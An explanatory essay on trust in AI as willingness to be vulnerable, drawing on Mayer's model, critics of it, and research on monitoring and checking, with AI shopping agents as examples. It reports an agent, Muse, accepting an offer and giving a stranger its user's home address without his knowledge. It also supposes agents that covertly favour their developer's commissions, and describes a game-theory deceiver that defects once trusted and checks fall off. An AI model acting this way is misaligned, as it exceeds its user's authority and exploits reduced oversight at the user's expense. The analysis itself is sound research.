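# Trust in AI as willingness to be vulnerable: definition, causes, measurement and effect on acceptance

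## What it means to trust by accepting vulnerability

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when they stand to lose something if it fails. The idea comes from management research, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust between two people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable. Researchers have since applied the definition to machines, hoping to explain why some people let a system act on their behalf while others, given the same system, do the job themselves.

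A user may let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, send email and make purchases from her own accounts. OpenAI sells one called Dots as part of ChatGPT. Dots can browse the web, write to people and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot keeps working after its user closes the chat. In a demonstration that Keverenge described in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar, proposed two food deliveries with prices, and waited for approval before placing the order. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user recently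 bought now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request if she agrees.

Such a user also has something to lose. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's rival agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" when he turned up late at night (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026).

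### The definition, clause by clause

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the user is the trustor (the party that trusts) and the agent is the trustee (the party that is trusted). They define trust as the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee's actions, in the expectation that the trustee will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

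Willingness is a state of mind. A user can be willing to let the agent answer her landlord without ever doing so, and she takes no risk until she acts. Trust therefore comes between her beliefs about the agent and her use of it. Mayer and colleagues criticized earlier researchers for confusing these three things, which made it unclear whether a given study was about the causes of trust, trust itself, or its results.

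Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Vulnerability is the main thing Mayer, Davis and Schoorman added to an earlier definition of trust by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. For Gambetta, trusting someone meant thinking it probable enough that he would help us, or at least not harm us, to consider cooperating with him. We can think this about a person without having anything at stake. Likewise, someone who asks an AI agent to suggest a film has almost nothing to lose, so she hardly needs to trust it. If she connects her mailbox and bank card, she risks her money, her private correspondence and her reputation with everyone she writes to.

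Some of that exposure begins before the agent does anything useful. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information studies at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history almost at once, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has already seen. The definition requires the trustor to recognise the risk, so a user who connects her card without realising that this exposes her past purchases is vulnerable on that point but has not accepted that vulnerability.

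The expectation concerns a particular action. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?" The user may be willing to let the agent reorder coffee but not write to her employer, so whether she trusts it depends on the action. The action also has to matter to her, because otherwise she would have nothing to lose.

The remaining clause concerns monitoring and control. Monitoring is checking what the trustee does, during or after the act, and control is the power to direct, correct or stop it. In the early 1990s, American companies were handing more work to self-directed teams, and Mayer and colleagues argued that trust would have to replace supervision where managers could no longer watch. The user of an agent that works while she sleeps is in a similar position, although she does have tools for monitoring and control. Activity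 View lets her watch and redirect a Dot's work, according to Keverenge, and Custom Rules let her block certain actions or require her approval for them. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that American subscribers can complete purchases within ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet, with their approval.

Monitoring an AI agent does not always let its owner control it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payment protocol that records what each participant in a transaction saw, in case of a dispute. The record is little help to an owner whose agent has already bought something she never approved.

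Readers have interpreted "irrespective" in the 1995 definition in two ways, and the choice between them matters for a product with many approval buttons. The definition also requires the trustee to be an identifiable party that the trustor perceives as acting with volition, which is awkward to apply to software.

### Cooperation, confidence and predictability

Three neighbouring ideas look like trust from the outside, and Mayer and colleagues spend several pages prising them off it.

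Cooperation is the easiest to mistake for trust because it is visible. In their example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager will punish the colleague for anything that harms her interests. Her behaviour looks like trust, but she cooperates because she perceives no risk. A person may also cooperate because she has no alternative, because nothing important is at stake, or because the other party's own motives already lead it to do what she wants. The same applies to AI. OpenAI now switches Dots on by default for its enterprise customers, and an office worker who uses one because her department expects it may be cooperating without trusting it.

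Trust differs from confidence in that the person has considered the alternatives. The distinction comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose example is a man who leaves home every morning without a weapon. If it never occurs to him to carry one, he is confident that the street is safe. He trusts only if he sees that others might let him down and goes out anyway. Similarly, a user who clicks through the permission screen without reading it has confidence in the agent, while one who considers answering her own email and then hands it over trusts the agent. Both have given the agent the same access, so a log of their settings would not show the difference.

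Trust requires more than predictability, because knowing what a party will do makes people willing to be vulnerable only if what it will do is good for them. Employees whose boss always "shoots the messenger" are almost certain how he will react to bad news, so they don't bring it to him. Similarly, an AI agent that accepted the first offer on every sale would be predictable, but few sellers would want to use it.

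### From first impressions to risk taking

Mayer and colleagues built a causal model around the definition, starting with the trustor. People differ in their propensity to trust, a stable, general readiness to trust others that varies with upbringing, personality and culture. This propensity matters most when a person knows nothing about the other party, and the higher it is, the more she will trust them. The psychologist Julian Rotter measured a similar trait by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." The extremes are people who repeatedly trust blindly where most others would see that they should not, and people whom no amount of evidence will persuade to trust. When a user first opens Dots, she has no record of its work to consult, so whether she trusts it depends largely on her propensity.

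As information arrives, beliefs about the trustee come in beside this trait. The model has three such beliefs, which together make up perceived trustworthiness.

Ability is the set of skills that lets the trustee get something done in a particular domain. An analyst may be excellent at technical work but poor with people, so her boss will give her the analysis and keep her away from the important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wishes her well, apart from any profit motive. A mentor who helps a younger colleague without obligation or reward is the standard example. Integrity is the trustor's belief that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A company may consistently pursue profit at any cost, but a customer who rejects that principle will not credit the company with integrity.

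Applied to the agent, these are the beliefs that it finds the right product and writes a decent email, that it works for the user and not for the shop, and that it keeps to the rules she has set. Whether software can wish anyone well is a harder question, but users can believe that it does.

Mayer and colleagues based their choice of three beliefs on earlier work, which had proposed anywhere from one factor to ten. They argued that the longer lists fit into theirs with little loss. For example, they placed loyalty and openness under benevolence, and fairness and promise-keeping under integrity. They also noted that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives three similar reasons for believing a speaker. This supports using a short list, but it doesn't establish how much each belief matters.

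Beliefs about a person's ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a shortage of any one may be enough to undermine trust. A mentor of great integrity may not know enough to be useful. A mentor with both integrity and ability may have no particular attachment to his younger colleague, who would then be unwise to confess her mistakes to him. A kind but incompetent mentor may damage her career. The hardest case Mayer, Davis and Schoorman discuss is a capable manager who treats other people badly but has been consistently generous to one employee. She might reason that he has always been good to her, or she might wonder when he will treat her badly too. Her conclusion depends partly on her propensity to trust, which affects both how much she trusts him before she has any information and how she interprets the information she has. They leave to later research how low each belief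 can fall before trust fails.

The model also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence becomes more important as the relationship develops. A newcomer can learn about someone's integrity from third parties and by watching, well before the two have had much to do with each other, but evidence of that person's benevolence towards her takes longer to build up.

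Propensity and the three beliefs together produce a level of trust, which the trustor compares with the risk she perceives in the situation. If the trust is greater, she acts. Mayer and colleagues call the act "risk taking in relationship", meaning behaviour that actually exposes the trustor to this particular trustee, such as a supervisor letting an employee handle an important account. The phrase "in relationship" limits the term to risks that involve another party. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he is gambling rather than trusting, because there is no other party for him to be vulnerable to.

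Perceived risk has a narrow meaning here. It covers the gains and losses that the trustor thinks likely for reasons that have nothing to do with this trustee, such as the sum of money involved. Doubts about the trustee's competence or goodwill are already in the level of trust, and to count them again as risk would be to count them twice. In symbols, with A, B and I for the three beliefs, P for propensity, T for trust and R for perceived risk:

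T = f(A, B, I, P), and the trustor takes the risk when T > R.

The notation is more exact than the theory, because Mayer and colleagues do not specify the function f or give a common unit for comparing trust with risk. The inequality implies only that more trust, or less perceived risk, makes the act more likely.

In this model, the outcome of trusting someone changes later trust by changing the trustor's beliefs about that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. The supervisor thinks better of an employee if she handles the account well and worse if she botches it. Earlier writers had suggested that outcomes change trust directly. In this model, the effect of a failure depends on which of the three qualities the trustor blames for it.

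The article contains no experiment. It ends with six propositions for others to test, and its authors warn that these concern one party's trust in another within an organisation and may not hold elsewhere. Tests of such propositions usually report a correlation or an effect size. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measurements move together. An r of 0.5 between trust and use means that differences in one go with about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the differences in the other, but it does not show which causes which. An effect size such as Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

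### The agent case in the model

Suppose the user is deciding whether an agent of this kind may reorder household supplies, up to $50 a week, without asking her each time. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, her trust is 5, because she is a moderately trusting person, the agent has handled her calendar well, and she has no reason to think it favours any particular shop. The perceived risk is 3, because a wrong order would be a nuisance but she could return it. Since her trust exceeds the perceived risk, she connects her card. Connecting it makes her vulnerable, even if the agent buys nothing for a fortnight.

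A change in her trust alone can change her decision. Before connecting the card, she reads about Robb and the stranger at his door. She concludes that agents have poor judgement about what to tell people, and she is less sure that they keep within their instructions, so her trust drops to 2. The groceries cost the same and the shop still takes returns, but 2 is less than 3, so she doesn't connect the card.

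Now suppose her trust is back at 5, but the order is for her sister's wedding. It comes from the same shop and requires the same skills from the agent, but it costs $3,000 and can't be returned. Her perceived risk rises to 8, so she places the order herself, though she thinks no worse of the agent than when she let it buy the coffee. The task stays the same in this example because ability is specific to a domain, so switching from groceries to legal letters would have changed her trust as well as the stakes.

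Someone who saw only her behaviour would record the same refusal both times. In the first case, the developer would have to change what she believes about the agent, while in the second it could instead reduce the potential loss with a spending cap or a right of return.

If a user lets an AI agent buy her groceries, the results give her evidence about whether to trust it. A month of correct deliveries should raise her estimate of its ability with groceries, but perhaps do little for her willingness to let it write to her employer. Two cartons of milk when she wanted one would lower that estimate. If the agent steadily drifted towards expensive brands, she might doubt that it was acting in her interest, and better software would not obviously repair that kind of damage to her trust.

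### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The user can believe that the agent is able, well disposed and honest. She can also be willing to be vulnerable to it, and she can actually depend on it by following its advice or letting it act, which researchers call reliance. In the simplest case each leads to the next, but one can easily occur without the next. A person with a low propensity to trust may think highly of the agent and still be unwilling to be vulnerable to it. In the wedding order example, the user is willing but does not rely on the agent because the stakes are too high. The user's beliefs may also be wrong, because perceived trustworthiness is her judgment of the agent and is separate from how well it actually performs.

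Reliance without much trust is probably common. Robb, who reviews consumer technology, told Sataua that he went into his sale "like a guinea pig" because he wanted to see what Muse would do. He depended on the agent and it exposed him to a real danger, but curiosity explains his behaviour at least as well as trust does. Adoption figures are ambiguous in the same way. Downloads of Muse rose steeply after its launch in September 2026, and the people who downloaded it must include some who trusted it, some who were curious, and some who had not thought about what they were handing over. Risk taking in relationship is narrower than reliance because, in the model, it results from trust, while reliance can have any motive.

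*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) distinguishes cognitive trust, which comes from judging that the other party is competent and reliable, from emotional trust, which comes from how one feels about that party. The user might let the agent answer her mail because she has checked forty of its drafts and found one mistake, or because she has grown fond of it. Such fondness is plausible. OpenAI presents Dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name, Keverenge notes, and Muse has an avatar that looks like a plush toy. Fondness may make her just as willing to hand over the mailbox, but it is not evidence of how often the drafts are wrong.

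## Whether an AI system can be trusted in this sense

Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, so they restricted their definition to trust in an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition", that is, by choice. An AI agent is identifiable enough, since it has a name, an account and a log of what it did. It is much less clear whether it acts by choice, or whether its users think it does.

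Mayer and colleagues' example of a farmer who gambles on the rain does not settle whether an AI system can be trusted, because it depends on the lack of another party and not on volition. They also consider the objection that the farmer might be trusting the system that produces weather forecasts. They answer that forecasters only supply information about the rain and have no control over it, so his opinion of their accuracy affects how risky planting seems to him. By that reasoning, a program that estimates what a used keyboard will sell for is like a forecaster. Muse, however, accepted an offer for Matt Robb's keyboard and gave out his address, so it brought about the outcome he was exposed to. In this respect, an AI agent is more like an employee than like the rain.

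Another of their examples suggests why volition matters. When a middle manager makes a decision that seems inconsistent with his earlier ones, his employees question his integrity, but they stop once they learn that he was following orders from above. People seem to treat an act as evidence of someone's character only if that person chose it. If an AI agent refuses to pay a seller by bank transfer because its developer has forbidden such payments, the user learns something about the developer's rules but very little about the agent.

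Still, the condition concerns what the trustor perceives, so the agent need not actually have a will. People do respond socially to software. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes research in which dominant users tended to like programs that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", and thought that an AI could have good intentions. Such findings make it likely that many users meet the condition, though probably not all. Taken literally, the definition fits a user who thinks her agent is choosing groceries for her, but not one who thinks of the same agent as an elaborate order form.

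Ella Glikson and Anita Williams Woolley, who reviewed the empirical research in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), avoid this awkward result by not limiting the definition to humans. A user can be willing to be vulnerable to an agent that holds her bank card, whatever she thinks of its will. The beliefs behind her willingness are harder to explain, because it is unclear what benevolence or integrity would be in a program.

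### Definitions written for machines

Lee and See wrote about people who supervise autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the world on someone's behalf, so the definition still requires vulnerability but doesn't require the agent to have volition.

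One approach groups the information that supports trust under performance, process and purpose. In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) changed the 1995 model more radically. They argued that technology has no will and no moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, and they replaced each belief in the model with one about something a machine can have without a will.

| Belief about a person | Counterpart in Lee and See | Counterpart in McKnight and colleagues |
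|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how dependably | Functionality: whether it has the features the task needs |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Reliability: whether it consistently operates properly |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | Helpfulness: whether it gives adequate help, for example through a help menu |

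The word "reliability" can mislead readers because these schemes use it differently. Lee and See count it as part of performance, along with ability, while McKnight and colleagues use it in place of integrity. In a finding that "reliability" raises trust, the word may therefore have either meaning.

McKnight and colleagues give the example of an airline pilot who can hand the controls to a co-pilot or to the autopilot. The pilot considers whether the co-pilot is willing to take a turn, but with the autopilot he considers only whether it can keep the plane on course and warn of danger. McKnight and colleagues kept the last part of the older model, a willingness to depend on the technology when something could go wrong. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) later tested measures of these ideas in *Trust in a specific technology*.

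This works well for a spreadsheet, one of their own examples, but less well for an agent. An agent might find every product its user asks for, never crash and have an excellent help page, yet steer her towards shops that pay its developer a commission. It would score highly on functionality, reliability and helpfulness, but she would still have a reason not to give it her card details. She would naturally explain this by saying that the agent is not on her side. Helpfulness can replace benevolence as a criterion only where the technology has no opportunity to act against the user's interests.

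Purpose comes closer, since in Lee and See's account an operator who knows what the designers intended will tend to trust the machine to do that. The commission would come under purpose because it is part of why the agent behaves as it does. Lee and See also say that operators can infer one kind of information from another. A user who notices that the agent keeps choosing the same expensive shop may infer something about how it ranks products, and from there about what its designers wanted. They argue that trust tends to be robust when it rests on several kinds of information and can be fragile when it rests on only one.

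But a machine can serve its designers' purpose perfectly even when that purpose is bad. Everett and colleagues make this point about a questionnaire whose "purpose" section covers whether the developers designed the system for a particular task, but not whether they meant well. Purpose can replace benevolence only if it includes whose interests the designers had in mind.

Whether users apply moral standards to machines is partly an empirical question. *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) compared two technologies, one more human-like than the other. Trust had stronger effects on the outcomes studied when the researchers measured it with human-like criteria for the more human-like technology and system-like criteria for the other. An earlier study, *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, 2011), ranked Facebook as the most human-like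 of three technologies, a recommendation agent second and Microsoft Access, a database program, last. Facebook's ranking calls for some caution, because its users may partly be trusting the people they meet there. An agent that has a name and a face and writes in sentences is presumably more human-like than a database. On this evidence, questions about benevolence and integrity should help to predict who will use it.

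That would not show that the agent has either quality, since a user may hand over her card because of a false belief as easily as a true one. Everett and colleagues accept this. They distinguish performance trust, which is about whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is about whether it is ethical and sincere. To have moral trust in a system, a person only needs to treat it as a moral agent. In one study they review, which covered 20 AI systems, judgments of performance were the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and judgments of morality were stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A shopping agent probably falls somewhere between these, and where it falls may depend on how often its user's interests conflict with its developer's.

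### Trust and mere reliance

Many philosophers would say that all of this describes reliance, not trust. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who held in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their possible ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting it. The difference shows when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, since he had made no commitment to them.

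Mark Ryan applied this line of thought to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which considers three accounts of trust. If trust is a rational estimate that the other party will do what we need, AI qualifies, but Ryan thinks such an estimate amounts only to reliance. If trust requires the trustee to be moved by good will, AI does not qualify because it has no emotions. Nor does it qualify if trust means holding the trustee to a moral obligation, since nobody can hold a program responsible for what it does. On this view, users rely on AI agents much as they rely on ordinary objects, although the agents can do more damage.

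The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues had already concluded that "people trust people, not technology". McKnight and colleagues replied that people say they trust their email to deliver messages, and that a pilot in bad visibility trusts his radar. They also argue that much of our trust in people has little to do with good will. A patient who lets a brain surgeon operate relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, since almost every doctor will try to operate well.

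Neither reply is decisive. People use the word "trust" loosely, so a philosopher can accept that we talk of trusting radar and still deny that we mean the same thing as when we talk of trusting a friend. The surgeon example may even support Baier's view. The patient can concentrate on the surgeon's skill because she takes his good intentions for granted, and if she learned that he wished her harm, his skill would make matters worse. Skill can also make matters worse in the agent that earns a commission, because a more persuasive agent can cost its user more.

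C. Thi Nguyen gives a more thorough defence of the idea that people can trust objects in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that one kind of trust is to stop questioning something. A climber trusts her rope when she stops thinking about whether it will hold and concentrates on the climb. She may feel something like betrayal if it breaks, even if she never believed that the rope had good will. His account would fit an accident described by Lee and See, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

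By Nguyen's test, a user trusts the agent when she has stopped reading its drafts before they go out. A user who approves every purchase may rely on the agent to find things, but she has not yet stopped questioning it. This seems right about much everyday software use. It fits less well with the 1995 definition, which requires the trustor to recognise the risk she is taking. Someone who never wondered whether the agent might send a foolish email is unquestioning, but Mayer and colleagues would call this confidence rather than trust. On both views, a user trusts the agent if she considered the risk once, accepted it, and then stopped checking.

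Alon Jacovi and his colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a person always trusts an AI system to keep to some contract, whether explicit or implicit. She trusts the system if she believes it will keep to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. Her trust is warranted if it results from the system actually being trustworthy in that respect. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) that Jacovi and his colleagues are among the researchers who treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute of the system, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat it as the trustor's perception.

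The idea of a contract explains well what went wrong for Robb. He had asked Muse to sell a keyboard, and accepting an offer was arguably within the terms. Giving a stranger Robb's home address without telling Robb broke a term that no one had written down because any human helper would have assumed it. One can say this without deciding whether Muse has a will. But a contract normally has another party who agreed to keep it, and Muse did not write its own terms of service, so the search for that party eventually leads to Meta.

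This dispute is partly about the word "trust". Everett and colleagues observe that even if AI cannot be in a relationship of trust, people may still treat it as something they can trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. A user's willingness to be vulnerable to her agent is real, and researchers can study its causes and effects whether or not they call it trust. Baier and Ryan's argument has more force against the beliefs behind that willingness. A user who thinks that the agent itself wishes her well is probably mistaken. The mistake could make her careless, and it also affects whom she blames.

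### The company behind the agent

One reply to the philosophers is that the user is trusting the people who made the agent. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) complain in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* that research has concentrated on artificial agents and the humans who encounter them. They consider the people who design, implement and deploy the agents crucial to any discussion of trust.

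Roger Mayer, who co-wrote the 1995 article, has since taken a similar view. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer treat AI as part of a sociotechnical system of people, organisations and machines. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a device by ascribing a mind to it, for example by saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and intends to warm it. Singh and Mayer warn that calling a machine benevolent in this way hides the people and organisations that determine how its users are treated.

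Singh and Mayer therefore look for benevolence and integrity in the technology together with the organisation that deploys it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman explained soon after their 1995 article appeared that their model was meant to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals. Singh and Mayer describe a sociotechnical system as "a technologically enhanced system of people", so they think the model can be extended to such systems too. They adjust the meaning of benevolence, because a loan applicant has no personal relationship with her bank or its software. It depends instead on whether she thinks the bank and its system care about her and people like her.

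Suppose that a bank's AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who disapprove of discriminating against single people may judge the system high in benevolence, because it is good to them, but low in integrity. The two judgements differ, as they did for the manager who was generous to one employee and bad to everyone else, and the couple can make both without believing that the software has feelings about marriage.

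A practical argument for directing trust at the developer is that describing AI as trustworthy may move responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. Everett and colleagues review this concern, and some critics call the shift "agency laundering". For example, a user who says that Muse betrayed Robb may forget to ask what Meta should have done. Users may also shift their own responsibility to the system. In a simulated drone strike task, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI assistance.

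However, "the developer" is rarely a single party. In Singh and Mayer's example of a rental car, Chrysler may have built the car, Hertz may own it, a customer drives it, and a franchisee maintains it. The shopping agent similarly involves the company that trained the model, the shops it buys from, the firm that handles the payment, and the user, who chose the settings. Any of them could cause an order to go wrong.

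Trust in the company cannot replace trust in the agent either. A user may think OpenAI is honest and well meaning but doubt that its agent can tell a wedding invitation from an advertisement. Another may suspect the company's motives but let the agent order coffee because it has never got the order wrong. *Trust in Technology* (Thatcher, Arsal and McKnight, 2004) distinguished beliefs about a technology, trust in its vendor, and willingness to depend on it, and found that beliefs about the technology directly affected how useful and how easy to use people thought it was. *Does Technology Trust Substitute Interpersonal Trust?* (Li, Rong and Thatcher, 2012) also treats trust in a technology as distinct from trust in people.

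For the agent case, it probably works best to separate the user's beliefs about ability from those about benevolence and integrity. Ability mostly concerns how the agent performs, which the user can judge from its record. Benevolence and integrity are easier to understand as beliefs about whose interests the agent and the company together serve and which rules they follow. The willingness to be vulnerable still concerns the agent, because the user gives the card to the agent.

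### Attitude or intention

Lee and See class the 1995 definition among those that treat trust as an intention, and reject it for that reason. They rely on a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. An attitude in this framework is a partly emotional evaluation of what one believes. Lee and See class trust as an attitude because too many other things affect what people intend and do. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

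Mayer and his colleagues called the willingness to be vulnerable "such an attitude" in 1995, but in his chapter with Singh it is an intention. The difference affects how to describe the user who lets her agent buy $50 of groceries but places the $3,000 wedding order herself. In the 1995 model, she trusts the agent equally in both cases and only the perceived risk differs. If trust is the intention to hand over a particular order, she has no such intention for the wedding order, so her trust is lower just because the price is higher. The 1995 model requires trust and risk to be separate, so willingness has to mean a general readiness to depend on the agent for this kind of task, which is close to an attitude.

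Defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help" also makes it hard to distinguish from the belief that the agent is good at its job, which the 1995 model treats as a cause of trust. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can or should fully separate the two, although they note that ratings of an AI's ability do not match ratings of trust perfectly. A person can expect an agent to handle her mail well and still be unwilling to let it. A study that records her expectation as trust will miss what is holding her back.

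Singh and Mayer object more strongly to moving the definition towards behaviour. They criticise a meta-analysis of research on trust in AI for defining trust as a form of reliance, because reliance can have causes other than trust and does not show why a person took the risk.

A developer that confuses a user's attitude toward an agent with her intention to use it may fix the wrong problem. A user may think well of the agent and be comfortable letting it answer her mail, but put off connecting the mailbox because the setup takes an evening. If the developer asks whether she intends to use the agent for her mail, she will say no, and the developer may conclude that she distrusts the agent and spend money on reassurance. If the developer asks how she would feel about depending on the agent, it will find no lack of trust and can work on the setup instead.

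## How monitoring and control affect trust

Suppose a user can read every email her AI agent drafts before it is sent, and after a few weeks she stops reading them. She may have come to trust the agent, or she may just be busy. Whether her behaviour could count as trust at all depends on how the word "irrespective" in the 1995 definition is interpreted.

### Two readings of "irrespective"

On a permissive reading, a user trusts an agent if she is willing to depend on it, whether or not she can check its work. On a strict reading, this willingness counts as trust only if she cannot check the work. *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)*, a theoretical article about the software that companies use to collect and analyse their data, builds on the 1995 model but defines trust in such a system as a willingness to depend on it and be vulnerable to it "without being able to monitor or control"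 its functioning.

The permissive and strict readings differ on the user who could read the drafts but doesn't. On the permissive reading, she may well trust the agent, and a good way to find out is to ask whether she would still let it write if she could no longer see the drafts. On the strict reading, she does not trust it, because she can look whenever she likes. The strict reading also implies that she could begin to trust the agent once the developer removed the drafts folder, without changing her mind about anything, which is odd if trust is a state of mind.

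The strict wording makes more sense in its original setting. An employee who uses a management information system usually did not program it, and it handles more data than she could go through. The wording also concerns the system's functioning, and the agent's user is in much the same position there, because she can see what the agent bought but not how the underlying model arrived at the purchase. If "monitor" means following the inner workings, almost everyone who uses AI meets the strict condition, so the condition no longer distinguishes people who check from people who don't.

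Mayer and colleagues may have encouraged the strict reading of "irrespective". They advise researchers to look for behaviour that involves vulnerability and a "lack of ability to monitor or control", and to treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk. But that advice is about risk taking, which is the outcome of trust, while "irrespective" is part of the definition of trust. A person who still has oversight can be willing to do without it, though she is fully exposed only when she gives it up.

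Oversight is also a matter of degree. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. A definition of trust that required oversight to be absent would need an arbitrary cut-off. It would also settle in advance whether control affects trust, because every approval button would by definition reduce how much trust was possible. A definition that allows oversight leaves that question to experiments, which is a good reason to prefer it.

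### When a check is worth its cost

People often stop checking because it takes time. In an invented example, an AI agent orders supplies for a small business owner and gets each order right with probability p. Checking an order takes time worth c to her and catches a mistake with probability d. A mistake that gets through costs her L.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss on each order is (1 − p)L. If she does, she pays c, and the expected loss falls to (1 − p)(1 − d)L. The check saves her (1 − p)dL on average, so she should skip it when

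c > (1 − p)dL.

Suppose c is $5, d is 0.8 and L is $500. If the agent is right 98% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 on average and is worth the $5 it costs. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the check saves only $4 and she should skip it. The break-even point is 98.75%.

At the break-even point, a user's checks would find one mistake per hundred orders, and few users could tell which side of that point they were on. Finding one mistake in forty orders suggests an accuracy of 97.5%, but an agent that was right 99% of the time would still make at least one mistake in forty orders about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the agent was better than break-even, the user would need about 300 checks in a row without finding a mistake, at a total cost of $1,500.

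Even if she had the right numbers, skipping the check to save money would not by itself be trust, because only p reflects her opinion of the agent. As with the wedding order, the stakes alone can change what she does. If the shop starts accepting returns and L drops to $200, a check at 98% accuracy saves $3.20 and she stops checking. If the agent instead starts presenting its orders less clearly, d might fall to 0.4 and the check would save $4. She would then stop checking because the agent had become harder to check, which an observer could mistake for growing trust.

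The calculation also begins after an office worker has handed the task to the agent, whereas trust concerns whether she is willing to hand it over. If she has no choice about using the agent, she could follow the rule exactly without trusting the agent. Someone who trusts the agent may still check its orders if a glance takes almost no effort.

Finally, the rule treats mistakes as accidents that happen equally often whether or not she is looking. That is reasonable for a misread product code, but less so if the agent serves a company that gains when she overpays.

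### Trust as reduced checking

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied what happens when the other party can take advantage of someone who has stopped checking. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well. Their players meet in pairs and play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

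In their example, an online shop's sales agent cooperates by recommending products that match what the customer has said she wants, and defects by pushing extras on her. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent and defects by insisting on a human adviser.

Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for this game, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move, which requires finding out what that move was. Most earlier models included no penalty for this, but Han and colleagues deduct 0.25 points for it in their standard case. They argue that the penalty is likely to be higher when people deal with AI agents, because users can see so little of what an agent does.

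The trusting strategy begins as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the player keeps cooperating and checks only at random, in about one round in four. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, a player loses 12.5 points to checks under tit-for-tat but only about 3.7 under the trusting strategy. The trusting strategy was the most common one in the model when each check deducted no more than about 0.3 points. When checks deducted much more, players who always defected took over.

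Checking less often also gives a dishonest partner more opportunity to exploit trust. Han and colleagues include a player who cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. If the partner checks one round in four, this deceiver can expect about four rounds of defection before a check exposes it. An intermediate rate worked best, because less frequent checks take less from the trusting player's payoff but give the deceiver longer. Where each check took little from the payoff and trusting players checked too rarely, the presence of these players reduced cooperation because deceivers did well by exploiting them.

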